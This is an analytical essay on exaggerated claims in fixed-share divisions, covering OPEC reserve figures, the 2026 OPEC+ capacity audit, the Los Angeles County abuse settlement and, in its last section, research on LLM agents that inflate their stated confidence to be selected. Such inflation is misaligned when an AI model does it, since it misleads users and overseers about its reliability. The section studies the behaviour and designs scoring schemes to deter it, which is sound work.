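The five increases total 237 billion barrels. Dates and sizes differ between series, but the overall pattern is the same. In the US Energy Information Administration figures given in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*, the increases for Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia come one or two years later, and Iraq's reserves rise by 53 billion barrels, from 47 to 100 billion, which is nearly twice the increase in the table.

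The usual explanation is that these countries overstated their reserves to get larger quotas. Hussain mentions it as one possibility, and *The Geography of Transport Systems* treats it as the main one. The increases came without significant new oil fields and while the oil price was falling. A falling price should, if anything, reduce reserves, because some oil is no longer worth extracting.

The rival explanation is that the earlier figures were too low. Foreign companies ran most of these fields until the 1970s, and they had little reason to prove oil reserves they didn't plan to sell for decades. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Six OPEC Nations Have 70.5% of World's Proven Oil Reserves* attributes Saudi Arabia's increase, from 169 billion barrels in 1987 to 252 billion at the end of 1988, to better exploration. An increase of about half is a lot for roughly a year of exploration, but the country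 could have revised its estimates for many known fields at once.

The timing doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations. Once quotas depended on reserves, a country that had under-reported had a reason to correct its figure and one that had reported accurately had a reason to exaggerate, so either would have raised its figure in the same few years.

Later production is better evidence of a country's reserves. Before the jump in its reported reserves, the United Arab Emirates claimed about 34 billion barrels. It pumped 13.9 billion from 1987 to 2004, and if it had continued at the pace of the second half of that period, less than 3 billion of the original 34 billion would be left by the end of 2026. Yet it planned to raise its capacity to 5 million barrels a day by 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Opec+'s new capacity audit, explained*. At that rate, 3 billion barrels would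 last less than two years. Unless the country has found a great deal of new oil since, the old figure was too low.

The new figure of 98.1 billion may still be wrong. Before the jumps, Kuwait, Iraq, Iran and the Emirates each reported between about 34 and 72 billion barrels. Afterwards, all four reported between 93 and 100 billion. There is no obvious geological reason for honest corrections to bring the four figures so close together, but countries competing for quotas have a reason to match each other. The long periods without change are also suspicious, because a country that pumps billions of barrels can keep the same reserves only by adding exactly as much as it extracts. Probably nobody was recalculating the figures, so they are unreliable, though not necessarily too high.

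DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a petroleum consultancy in Dallas, audited the reserves of Saudi Arabia's national oil company, Saudi Aramco, before it sold shares in 2019. The Saudi government announced that the audit had found slightly more oil than the kingdom had been reporting. An audit three decades later can't show what the country knew in 1988, but it is evidence against a large exaggeration. Outside firms don't usually audit national figures. Our World in Data (2025) warns that the standard series on proved reserves does not necessarily meet the standards that apply to companies, such as those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

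Both explanations are therefore probably right in part. A country could even have gone from reporting too little to reporting too much.

Whether or not the new figures were accurate, the increases largely cancelled out as a way of gaining quota. If quotas had depended on reserves alone, Saudi Arabia's share of the five countries' total would have fallen from 43 to 40 percent, even though it added 85 billion barrels. Only the Emirates would have gained, going from 8 to 15 percent. These shares assume that each country's old figure was the later level in the table minus the increase. If Saudi Arabia had kept its old figure while the other four raised theirs, its share would have been 31 percent. As in the estate game, a party has to raise its claim just to limit what it loses when the others raise theirs.

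The incentive to inflate figures disappears when quotas no longer limit production. In 2005, OPEC's members were producing at or near capacity, and Hussain argued that this was a good time for them to publish honest figures because a larger quota would have been worth little to them.

### What the auditors had to measure

After OPEC+ formed in 2016, it calculated cuts from baselines. In recent years, the baseline for most members was their production in October 2018. PE Media Network, an energy publisher, describes how baselines drifted away from what members could produce. A country with a baseline of 2 million barrels a day and a capacity of 1.8 million could agree to cut 100,000 barrels a day and still pump at full capacity. EnterpriseAM reports that 12 of the 18 members with quotas were producing less than their targets in October 2025.

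On 30 November 2025, OPEC+ ministers approved a new method that uses each country's "maximum sustainable production capacity" as the reference for its 2027 baseline, according to their statement, reproduced in SHANA's *40th OPEC+ meeting sets course for market stability through 2026* (2025). Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) gives its definition as the most crude oil per day, on average, that a country can bring into production within 90 days and sustain for a year, including planned maintenance.

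Averaging output over a full year makes this a strict standard. A country that could pump 5 million barrels a day for three months, but would average 4.6 million over the year because of repairs, has a capacity of 4.6 million. The International Energy Agency also allows 90 days to reach full output but requires only that a country sustain it for an "extended period". A third measure, nameplate capacity, is what engineers designed a facility to handle, and it does not reflect the fact that ageing fields produce more and more water with the oil.

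Capacity is easier to check than reserves. Engineers can examine wells, reservoir pressure and drilling schedules, and a country that overstates its capacity may one day have to produce the amount it claimed. The result is still an estimate, because a member that keeps to its quota doesn't pump at full capacity, and a complete test would mean exceeding the quota for a year. The assessments also consider planned drilling and new projects, so the assessors have to judge which projects will finish on time.

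DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a US firm, got the job of assessing 19 of the 22 members. Russia, Venezuela and Iran, all under sanctions, objected to a US firm. OPEC+ planned to have another firm, reportedly an Indian one, assess Russia and Venezuela. Iran got no assessment of its fields. Its capacity for 2027 would be its average production from August to October 2026, as estimated by the outside sources that OPEC already uses to monitor quotas.

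Iran's measure is easier to verify than the others, but it reflects three months of output rather than what the country could sustain for a year. It rewards Iran for pumping as much as possible in those months. It could also penalise Iran for events unrelated to its oilfields, because the country was at war with the United States by then.

### An equal percentage for everyone

EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg, reports that after the assessments each member's quota was to be the same percentage of its capacity. This is the proportional rule, with assessed capacity as the claim.

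Suppose the members' capacities add up to 50 million barrels a day and the group wants to produce 40 million. Each member may then use 80 percent of its capacity. If the auditors assess Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million, its quota is 3.92 million. If they assess it at 5.2 million and the other members' figures stay the same, its quota is about 4.14 million. At about $91 a barrel, the price that Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026) gives for late November 2026, the extra 215,000 barrels a day would bring in roughly $7 billion a year before costs. The other members together would have to produce 215,000 barrels a day less.

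Under the proportional rule, a member gets a larger quota for every extra unit of capacity it claims, so the audit is the only check on exaggeration. Even a perfect audit would leave members with a reason to build more capacity than they need. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented this as an advantage, saying the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning in exploration and production. In the example, though, if every member expanded its capacity by a tenth and the total quota stayed at 40 million, no member's quota would change and all the new capacity would stand idle.

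PE Media Network warns of a race to add capacity, and adds that prices could crash if members released the surplus onto the market. EnterpriseAM also expected a wave of investment, especially in the Gulf, where new capacity is cheapest. Abu Dhabi's state oil company planned to invest $150 billion over five years. Nigeria and Kazakhstan would find it harder to keep up because their fields cost more to develop. Under the audit, a country's claim is true but far more expensive to make, because the country has to drill wells, whereas in the 1980s it could raise its reserves by changing a number in a report.

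### Iraq and Kazakhstan reject their figures

OPEC+ was due to use the assessments to set quotas for 2027 at a meeting on 29 November 2026. A few days earlier, Iraq had challenged its preliminary assessment. This put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, Reuters, 2026), but at 5 million according to *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, citing Bloomberg), which gives Iraq's own figure as 5.2 million. Kazakhstan also disputed its assessment as too low.

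OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham Al Ghais, had described the process as "independent and objective", but an independent process can still be inaccurate, and Iraq may sincerely believe it can produce 5.2 million barrels a day. The gap is only about 6 percent, and two competent engineers could differ by that much over a few unfinished projects. But almost any country in Iraq's position would have a reason to dispute a low figure, so an outsider can learn little from Iraq's objection about which number is right.

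Iraq also wanted a higher quota than any capacity assessment could give it. Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026) reports that Mohsen al-Mandalawi, Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy affairs, said the country was in talks to raise its quota to 5.9 million barrels a day. That is more than Iraq itself said it could sustain, and a quota set as a percentage of capacity can't exceed capacity. If the quota were 80 percent of capacity, Iraq would need a capacity of almost 7.4 million barrels a day.

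Iraq based part of its argument on need. A senior Iraqi energy official told Reuters that Iraq needed to produce more to support its economy and that other members, including Saudi Arabia, were not under the same economic pressure. The oil minister said that Iraq had to rebuild its infrastructure and should get "special consideration", according to Semblen's *OPEC+ Meeting on 2027 Output Targets* (2026), a news digest. Need may be a fair basis for a larger share, but it is not part of the proportional rule, so Iraq had to make this case to the other governments rather than the auditors.

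The ministers postponed the decision to 6 June 2027, or earlier if market conditions allowed, and gave the countries that wanted further talks with the consultants until the end of March 2027. Delegates said existing output targets would continue through the first quarter. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (2026) reports that the ministers still endorsed the audit's assessments as a reference for the 2027 baselines.

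### How much the war explains

OPEC+ itself blamed the delay on market conditions and uncertainty, and this explanation had a real basis. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting disrupted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil exports. Iraq was among the countries that lost the most exports. Russia, whose refineries and other energy infrastructure were under attack in its war with Ukraine, produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million.

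War makes capacity harder to measure because low output may reflect a blocked shipping route, a damaged pipeline or a field in permanent decline. Jorge Leon, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, said that every country that was producing too little now had a "credible argument that the shortfall is temporary". The auditors can't refute that argument until the fighting stops.

The war also made it easier to postpone the capacity decision. In Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026), Leon says that the group would enter 2027 producing over two million barrels a day less than its quotas allowed. Countries that can't fill their current quotas gain little from higher ones. But the war also gave Iraq a stronger reason to ask for more. World Oil's *Iraq seeks higher OPEC quota amid post-war production push* (2026) reports that in June Iraq was seeking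 a higher quota to recover revenue lost during the conflict.

Delegates told Reuters that Iraq's challenge had held up the assessment. That is compatible with the official explanation. The reports don't show whether the group would have overruled Iraq in peacetime, but Kazakhstan's objection suggests there would have been a dispute anyway.

### Leaving the group

Iraq could press its case by threatening to leave OPEC, an option that a creditor in a bankruptcy court doesn't have. In June 2026, a senior oil ministry official said that Iraq would have to consider all available options if its quota didn't rise significantly, and other sources said that officials had discussed leaving (Reuters, *Iraq to consider all options if OPEC quota is not raised*, 2026). Shortly before the November meeting, Iraqi officials discussed suspending the country's membership if OPEC kept refusing, then called Saudi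 officials to ask again for a higher quota. The Saudis said no, according to the senior energy official. The day after the meeting, three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspension or exit.

Iraq's oil ministry denied that the country intended to suspend its OPEC membership. In *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026), the ministry calls its position on capacity "purely technical", rejects reports of a dispute with Saudi Arabia and says that nobody had pressed Iraq to leave. But Reuters had reported that US officials encouraged Iraq's prime minister that summer to consider leaving. The denial may be accurate about the government's decision even if some officials were discussing an exit. *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (Ya Libnan, 2026) describes a split between officials who thought the limits held back revenue and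 others, at the oil ministry and the state oil marketer, who thought membership supported prices and gave Iraq influence.

The other members had reason to take the possibility seriously. Angola had left OPEC in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it wanted. On 28 April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. The statement, published in full in WAM's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC and OPEC+* (2026), cites the country's long-term economic strategy, its growing investment in domestic energy production and a review of its "current and future capacity". It refers to the "even greater sacrifices" the country had made as a member but does not mention quotas. According to news reports, the Emirates had sought a higher quota for years and wanted to raise production sharply.

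The Emirates left before the audit was finished, although observers had expected the new system to favour it. So its exit can't have been a reaction to a low assessment. A country with a large verified capacity may still object to leaving some of it unused.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a member may use a fraction $f$ of its capacity $k$ and sells at a price $P$. If it leaves, it can sell its full capacity, but the price drops to $P'$. Ignoring production costs and any retaliation, it earns more by leaving when

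$$kP' > fkP, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{P'}{P} > f$$

With $f$ at 80 percent, leaving pays unless it lowers the price by at least a fifth. Capacity cancels out of the condition, so a higher assessment for everyone would make no difference, but an assessment that is too low for one member gives that member more reason to leave. If Iraq could really produce 5.2 million barrels a day and received a quota of 3.92 million, it would be using only 75 percent of its capacity, and leaving would pay unless the price fell by about a quarter. While the war restricted shipping, Iraq could not have sold all the extra oil, so most of the gain would have come later.

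If Iraq would earn more outside the group, its warning describes its disagreement point. If it would earn less and is warning that it will leave only to make the others give way, the warning is closer to a threat. The split among Iraqi officials suggests they didn't agree on which it was.

The audit narrowed the dispute over numbers. Iraq's objection concerned 6 percent of its assessed capacity, whereas in 1987 it raised its reported reserves by 39 percent without having to convince anyone. Capacity and reserves are different quantities, and nobody knows what Iraq would have claimed without an auditor. The dispute shifted to the consultants' findings, and OPEC+ had no court above the governments to settle it. It also could not deter exaggeration with heavy fines, because a member would leave before paying a fine larger than the benefit of staying.

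## The Los Angeles County abuse settlement

In April 2025, Los Angeles County agreed to pay $4 billion to people who say they were sexually abused as children in its juvenile halls, its foster homes and a children's shelter. The settlement now covers more than 11,000 claims and is the largest of its kind in US history. Engineers assessing an oil producer can examine its wells, but the retired judges dividing this settlement have to assess accounts of abuse from as long ago as 1959, often without any records.

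The dispute since then has been about how many of the claims are true. No one seriously doubts that children were abused in these places. The shelter, MacLaren Children's Center, closed after it emerged that officials had ignored reports of abuse for decades, according to Insurance Journal's *LA County Told to Pause $4B in Abuse Payouts* (2026). Many survivors could not sue until 2020, when a California law, AB 218, raised the age limit for such lawsuits from 26 to 40 and opened a three-year window for older claims.

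### Who pays for a false claim

Louis Meisinger, a retired judge, sets most of the awards. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge will vet L.A. County sex abuse settlement* (2025) reports that they range from $100,000 to $3 million, depending on the severity of the abuse, its effect on the person's life and the amount of evidence. The county pays them over five years, unless a claimant chooses a single payment of $150,000. Kathryn Barger's office, in *Barger motion unanimously approved to investigate alleged fraud in sexual abuse lawsuits* (2025), puts lawyers' fees at $1.5 billion, which leaves about $227,000 per claimant on average. (Barger is one of the county's elected supervisors.)

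The total stayed the same as more claimants joined. When the county announced the deal, it covered nearly 7,000 claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In unprecedented payout, L.A. County will settle sex abuse claims* (2025). The average before fees was about $570,000 per claim then, and is about $364,000 with 11,000 claims. The later claims may well be true, but each one leaves less for the others, as an extra claimant did in the estate game.

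The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, argues that false claims harm survivors by reducing their compensation. If the $4 billion is fixed, a single false award of average size costs each of the other claimants only about $33, so no survivor has much reason to look for false claims. But if a tenth of the claims were false, genuine claimants would lose an average of about $40,000 each.

It is less clear who benefits when a reviewer rejects a claim. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office says in *District Attorney Hochman Files Application to Intervene* (June 2026) that genuine claimants would receive a larger share. But the Los Angeles Times reports that the county saves money when a claim leaves the settlement, although the claimant can then sue separately and might win more from a jury. If the county keeps that money, better checking helps taxpayers but may not help survivors.

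### Payments outside a benefits office

In the autumn of 2025, the Los Angeles Times article *In the biggest sex abuse settlement in U.S. history* reported on seven people who said they had received money to sue the county. Reporters met them outside a benefits office in South Los Angeles. The seven described payments of about $20 to $200. Most said they had suffered abuse in juvenile halls but had not planned to sue. Two said recruiters had told them to invent a story. *L.A. County to pay out an additional $828 million for victims* (Ellis, 2025) reported that by mid-October the newspaper had found nine people who said recruiters had paid them. Four of the nine said someone had told them to make up their claims.

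One man said he had never been in juvenile hall. He said a recruiter gave him a script and told him not to worry about fact-checking, because the county had no records of who had been in its facilities decades ago. He lost the script before the lawyers called, so he improvised.

Downtown LA Law Group, which represents about 2,700 people in the settlement, had filed lawsuits for all nine. The firm denies paying anyone to sue and has said it would never "encourage or tolerate anyone lying about being abused". It also said it was screening its cases again to remove false or exaggerated claims. The newspaper could not reach the recruiters, and the allegations against the firm remain unproven.

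California bans people who aren't lawyers from soliciting clients for a law firm, whether or not the clients' claims are true. A payment doesn't make a claim false, and it may bring in survivors who would otherwise never have sued. The risk comes from the fees the recruiters reportedly earned. A man who sold phones beside them said they told him they got a fee for each person they signed up. If so, they would have earned as much from a false claim as from a true one.

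Some of the clearest evidence of false claims comes from other law firms' court filings. Becker Law Group said that four of its clients had recently told it they weren't abused. Slater Slater Schulman, which has more clients in the settlement than any other firm, said that one of its clients "should not have been included". These few cases show that the settlement included unfounded claims, but not how many.

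### Why the county settled before checking

The county settled without taking depositions, in which lawyers question a claimant under oath before trial. Most of the lawsuits used a pseudonym for the claimant, did not name the abuser, and described the abuse in a sentence or two. The county could not check the claims against its files because it had thrown out many of the relevant records. California law requires counties to destroy many juvenile criminal records, as *$4 billion sex abuse case in limbo* (2026) points out.

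Victims of childhood abuse often take decades to disclose it, so a long silence is not a sign of lying. Sharman, in *L.A. County Begins Making Nearly $5 Billion in Payouts to Survivors*, cites research by Lucy McGill and Rosaleen McElvaney that puts the average age of disclosure between 40 and 50. Children often blame themselves or fear what will happen if they tell. Many of the Los Angeles claimants say they did tell staff at the time, and that staff often accused them of lying.

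The county also had a financial reason to settle quickly. In 2023, a jury awarded $135 million for the abuse of two students in a California school district, and thirty verdicts of that size would cost more than the whole settlement. A lump sum limited what the county would pay, but it also gave the county less reason to question claimants, since extra claims would not raise the total. The law requires claimants over 40 to file a therapist's certificate that their claim has a reasonable basis, but the county let many cases into the settlement without one. Its outside lawyer, Andy Baum, told a judge, "We had a gun to our head".

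### How reliable is the figure of 81 percent?

Hochman opened a criminal investigation in November 2025. In January 2026, at his request, the county agreed to hold back payments, and it put about $396 million in trust. In a letter of 21 May, he wrote that the share of fraudulent claims "may be as high as 81 percent". The Daily Journal's *LA DA alleges possible fraud, seeks stay of $4B abuse settlement* (2026) reports that in June he asked a court to halt payments until 31 December 2026. He argued that paying sooner would make witnesses less cooperative and the money harder to trace.

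The figure is a preliminary estimate by prosecutors, and no court has adopted it. Hochman told the judge that government databases suggested most claimants had never stayed in the facilities they named, but he would give details only in private. His office also acknowledged it lacked complete information on some claimants, particularly those whose cases had gone through child welfare court.

Missing records could account for much of the figure. Suppose that the 81 percent are simply the claimants for whom investigators found no record. Let $f$ be the share of claimants who never stayed in the facility they named, and $r$ the chance that investigators can find a record of someone who did. The remaining 19 percent must then be people who stayed there and left a record:

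$$(1-f)\,r = 0.19$$

The same search result is compatible with very different amounts of fraud:

| Chance of finding a real resident's record | Share of claimants who were never there |
|---|---|
| 100% | 81% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 19% | 0% |

A search of this kind would also miss anyone who did stay in a facility but invented the abuse.

Claimants' lawyers say the investigators have already flagged people wrongly. Raymond Boucher said school transcripts placed one of his flagged clients at the shelter. According to court papers described in MyNewsLA's *Abuse Survivors Challenge DA Hocman’s Stay of $4B in Payouts* (2026), records prove that another flagged client was in foster care and at the shelter. If these accounts are right, a missing record justifies asking for more evidence but is a poor basis for calling someone a fraud.

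### The ruling and the first payments

Judge Lawrence Riff denied Hochman's request on 25 June 2026. He found that prosecutors had not justified entering the civil case or freezing the payments, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge denies DA's bid to pause $4B abuse settlement payouts* (2026). He ruled without prejudice, so Hochman can ask again. The decision did not determine how many claims are false.

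Sharman reports that the county was due to begin paying the first $600 million in early July. The Daily Journal's *Judge keeps MacLaren Hall sex abuse cases on track for trial* (2026) reports that payments were moving forward that month, and *First Payouts in LA's $4B Abuse Case*, a blog post from the law firm The Bloom Firm, says the county has issued the first cheques.

In June, the State Bar, which regulates California's lawyers, charged two founding partners of Downtown LA Law Group over personal injury claims in states where they allegedly had no licence. None of the clients involved was part of the abuse settlements.

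### What more checking would have cost survivors

Boucher estimated that a six-month delay could cost claimants as much as $30 million, because many had taken out high-interest loans against their awards. That is less than one percent of the settlement. If the money from rejected claims went back to the other claimants, a delay that exposed false claims worth $40 million would have left them better off as a group.

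The delay would have hurt some claimants more than others, though. The flagged woman who had been in foster care was homeless and struggling to find food, according to her lawyers, and the delay would have cost her another $3,180. They said another flagged client was in a healthcare facility and might not live out the year. Hochman was willing to clear verified hardship cases first, but both women were on his list of suspect claims, so they might have waited longest.

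Claimants' lawyers disagreed about the delay. The Daily Journal names nine firms that opposed it and nine that supported it, including one that had stayed out of the settlement.

Being questioned can distress honest claimants. One man who sued over abuse at two county facilities said he still had nightmares every night and had to keep retelling his story. "It keeps opening old wounds," he said. The court-cost model measures the burden of proof only in money, so it leaves out this distress.

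### What each safeguard deters

Every claimant must now give a detailed written account of the abuse and its effects under penalty of perjury, according to Los Angeles County (2025). The requirement is most likely to deter people who signed up casually for a small payment, because they would now have to write several pages of lies and risk prosecution. It is less likely to deter someone who believes the county has no records that could contradict them.

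The county introduced this requirement in October 2025, six months after announcing the settlement. The New York Law Journal's *The Cautionary Story of Los Angeles County's $4 Billion Sex Abuse Settlement* (2025) recommends making a sworn claim form a condition of settling. A defendant would then know more about the claims before agreeing to a total.

Individual review can deter exaggerated claims as well as invented ones. The largest award is thirty times the smallest, so even a genuine survivor could gain by overstating what happened. Claimants under suspicion must satisfy an independent reviewer, who can ask for further proof. Downtown LA Law Group has agreed to pay for an additional review of its clients' claims, which may include an interview. The county keeps its screening methods secret so that people can't prepare for them. But because awards depend partly on evidence, survivors can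 receive less when the county has destroyed records that would have supported their claims.

The original rules had two weak points. Claimants who took the single payment of $150,000 could skip the review. This spared survivors from questioning, but it also offered people making false claims more than the $100,000 minimum. The county could pay $50,000 to resolve a claim that the reviewer thought was fraudulent, though Ellis reports that the county later said such claims would receive nothing.

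Hochman also offered "use immunity" to claimants who admit a false claim and cooperate fully. LAist explains that prosecutors would not use these claimants' own statements against them. Prosecutors could still charge them, and the offer does not extend to lawyers, according to the Daily Journal's *LA DA investigating several firms for possible false sex abuse claims*. The offer does little to deter false claims. It is mainly useful against recruiters, who have to worry that anyone they signed up might identify them. A false claimant who accepts the offer gives up the award, so it will mostly attract people who expect to be caught.

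### The smaller settlement

In October 2025, the county announced a separate settlement of $828 million for 414 claimants, or about $2 million each. This was more than five times the average in the larger settlement. Three firms that specialise in sexual abuse cases had left the joint negotiations because they expected to get more for their clients on their own. Their lawyers later said they were also concerned about how little the parties had investigated the claims and about warning signs of fraud.

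Payments from the smaller settlement were going out by March 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *$828M LA County sex abuse case pays out as $4B deal falters* (2026), while the larger settlement was still on hold. Careful preparation probably helped, but 414 claims are also much easier to review than 11,000, and Hochman's request for a halt did not cover the smaller settlement.

The three firms may have taken on more severe or better-documented cases, so the gap between the averages doesn't measure what false claims cost survivors in the larger group. But the firms' clients clearly benefited from not having to share a fixed sum with thousands of people who joined later.

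## AI agents that overstate their confidence to be selected

Some systems put the same question to several AI agents and use only the best answers. To choose among them, a coordinating program can ask each agent how likely its answer is to be right and keep the answers with the highest estimates. The agents' own estimates then determine which agents the system uses, much as creditors' own claims determine their shares.

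An agent's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy even when it gains nothing by exaggerating. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, examined a common design in which the most confident agent speaks next. In their main test, the agents stated an average confidence of 79 percent and were right 52 percent of the time. In two other tests, picking the most confident agent did 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse than picking at random.

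*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the confidence that agents report when they gain by being selected.

### Six agents and two places

The main experiment used 200 queries that required finding documents on the web. For each query, six agents each proposed a contribution and estimated the probability that it was relevant. Two agents ran on the model Qwen3-4B, two on Qwen3-8B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The platform used the two contributions with the highest estimates.

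To separate exaggeration from ordinary error, Zhou and colleagues held each agent's contribution, evidence and first estimate fixed. They then asked the same model for its confidence again under three conditions, and told it the reward rule for each.

| Condition | Average change in confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again, no reward | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
| Reward for selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
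| Reward for selection, penalty for inaccuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column covers only agents whose first estimate was too low to win a place. Each query usually has four such agents and only two places, so the figure must count agents whose later estimates passed the cutoff set by the first estimates, rather than agents that won a place. When nearly all of them pass, the ranking no longer shows which contributions are best.

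The models' answers also varied in the neutral condition, which offered no reward. They moved an average of 0.185 from their first estimates, but none of these changes took an agent over the cutoff, so random variation doesn't explain the crossings. The experiment shows that these models exaggerate when someone tells them they will be rewarded for it, but it doesn't show that they exaggerate whenever a system ranks them by confidence.

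### How a confidence report compares with a claim

In the terms of a claims problem, the two places are the estate, an agent's own estimate is its entitlement, and the confidence it reports is its claim. An agent never loses its place by reporting higher confidence, just as a higher claim never reduces an award under the standard division rules. If every agent reports the maximum, the tie-breaking rule determines which agents get the places, and their estimates have no effect, just as the entitlements had no effect in the estate game.

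An agent with a high estimate should be selected because its contribution will probably be useful, not because it is owed anything, as a creditor is. Exaggeration therefore also harms the user, who gets a worse answer. Zhou and colleagues measured this harm in a simulation of 50 database faults, in which six specialist agents competed to have their diagnoses passed on. A program chose the report that gave each agent the highest score. When the score combined a reward for selection with a penalty for inaccuracy, the two selected diagnoses met the test for success in 63 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent when the agents reported honestly.

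A single confidence report is also harder to prove false than a claim about a debt, which a court can compare with the contract. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence and turns out to be wrong may have been honest, since an accurate report of 90 percent should still be wrong one time in ten. Exaggeration shows up only over many reports, and even then it can look like honest overconfidence.

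Finally, the places are indivisible, so an agent just below the cutoff can win a whole place by adding a hundredth to its reported confidence. A creditor who claims one more unit, by contrast, receives at most one more unit.

### Why the penalty for inaccuracy was too weak

The penalty was based on the Brier score, a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy. If an agent reports the probability $r$, its score is $1-(r-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the contribution is relevant and 0 if it isn't. For an agent whose own estimate is $q$, the expected score is

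$$1 - q(1-q) - (r-q)^2$$

This is highest when $r$ equals $q$, so honesty is the best policy if the score is the only reward. Overstating by $d$ lowers the expected score by $d^2$. If the score has weight $\eta$ and a place is worth $b$, an exaggeration that wins a place is profitable when

$$b > \eta d^2$$

Suppose an agent's estimate is 0.40 and it has to beat a rival at 0.50 to win a place. Reporting 0.51 incurs a penalty of $0.11^2$, or about 0.012. Zhou and colleagues set both the value of a place and the weight of the score at 1, so the agent gains 1 and loses 0.012. With these settings, the penalty can never outweigh a place, because it is the square of a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. The agents that stayed below the cutoff missed a gain, at least if the others kept to their first estimates.

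More agents exaggerated when the payoffs were easier to see. In a second experiment with the same reward and penalty, the agents could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report, and 75.3 percent crossed the cutoff. A weak penalty may therefore deter only agents that haven't worked out how weak it is.

A heavier penalty deters more agents, but no fixed weight deters them all. Deterring the agent in the example takes a weight of about 83, and deterring one that needs to add only 0.01 to its stated confidence takes a weight of 10,000. The steeply rising fine in the court example was also weak against small lies.

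### An audited score in four parts

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment scheme called the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. The platform first offsets the benefit of selection by deducting from each selected agent exactly what the place is worth to that agent.

The platform then audits contributions at random for relevance. Each contribution has the same chance of an audit, 0.3 in the experiments, whatever the agent reported and whether or not the platform selected it. The platform divides payments that depend on the audit result by this chance. An agent therefore receives 3.3 times the normal amount if its contribution is audited and nothing if it isn't, so its average payment is the same as if every contribution were audited.

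The next step is to charge agents for displacing others. A selected agent earns a credit if its contribution proves relevant, and pays according to the reported confidence of the agent it displaced. Suppose both places count equally, the credit is 1 and the rival reports 0.50. If the agent's own estimate is 0.40, it can expect to earn 0.40 from taking the rival's place but has to pay 0.50, for an expected loss of 0.10. With an estimate of 0.60, it would expect to gain 0.10. A place is therefore worth taking only if the agent's contribution is more likely to be relevant than the one it displaces. Prices in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction work the same way.

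These three parts remove an agent's incentive to exaggerate in order to be selected, but they don't give it a reason to report its exact estimate. In one simulated case, an agent with an estimate of 0.165 would have received the same payoff for any report from 0.01 to 0.36. The fourth part, the Brier score, breaks this tie in favour of the true estimate. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with all four parts, an agent's expected payoff is highest when it reports its own estimate, whatever the other agents report.

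### The simpler alternative

In theory, offsetting the benefit and scoring accuracy are together enough to remove the reason to overstate. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback if the mayor rents it, so they have a reason to overstate the chance of rain. Boutilier's solution is to cancel the forecaster's interest in the decision and then pay for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring.

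The table shows what the agent in the example would gain by reporting 0.51 instead of 0.40.

| Payment scheme | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|
| Reward for selection only | 1 |
| Reward for selection, penalty for inaccuracy | 0.988 |
| Compensated scoring | −0.012 |
| Audited pivot scoring | −0.112 |

An agent that exaggerates loses money under the last two schemes, but it loses much more under the audited one. An agent that slightly misjudges its payoffs is therefore less likely to exaggerate under the audited scheme.

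When the models could use the payoff tool, both schemes nearly eliminated exaggeration:

| Result | Penalty only | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from first estimate | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents that crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Brier loss (lower is more accurate) | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

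The simpler scheme kept reports closer to the first estimates and more often led to the selection that honest reports would have produced. It was also easier for the agents to use. They chose the report with the highest payoff 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent under the audited scheme.

The audited scheme's lower Brier loss is weak evidence in its favour. Honest reports would have scored about 0.414, so the agents must have misreported their estimates in ways that happened to be more accurate. The estimates themselves were poor, since reporting 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, and neither scheme can correct an honest but wrong estimate.

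The audited scheme's advantage is that mistakes affect it less. In simulations where a program chose the reports using slightly wrong payoff figures, the errors changed the selection in 18.6 percent of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2 percent under the audited scheme. A platform could also make compensated scoring, the simpler scheme, more robust by giving accuracy more weight, but getting similar results took about eight times the weight.

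### What the platform has to know

Both schemes rely on the platform knowing what selection is worth to each agent. Suppose a place is worth 1.05 but the platform deducts only 1. The agent in the example would gain 0.038 by exaggerating under compensated scoring, but would still lose 0.062 under the audited scheme. In simulations with an error of 5 percent, the audited scheme produced the honest selection 46.5 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for compensated scoring. Even a small error therefore made more than half of the audited scheme's selections wrong. Real errors could be much larger, because selection might bring an agent's developer publicity or sales that the platform can't observe.

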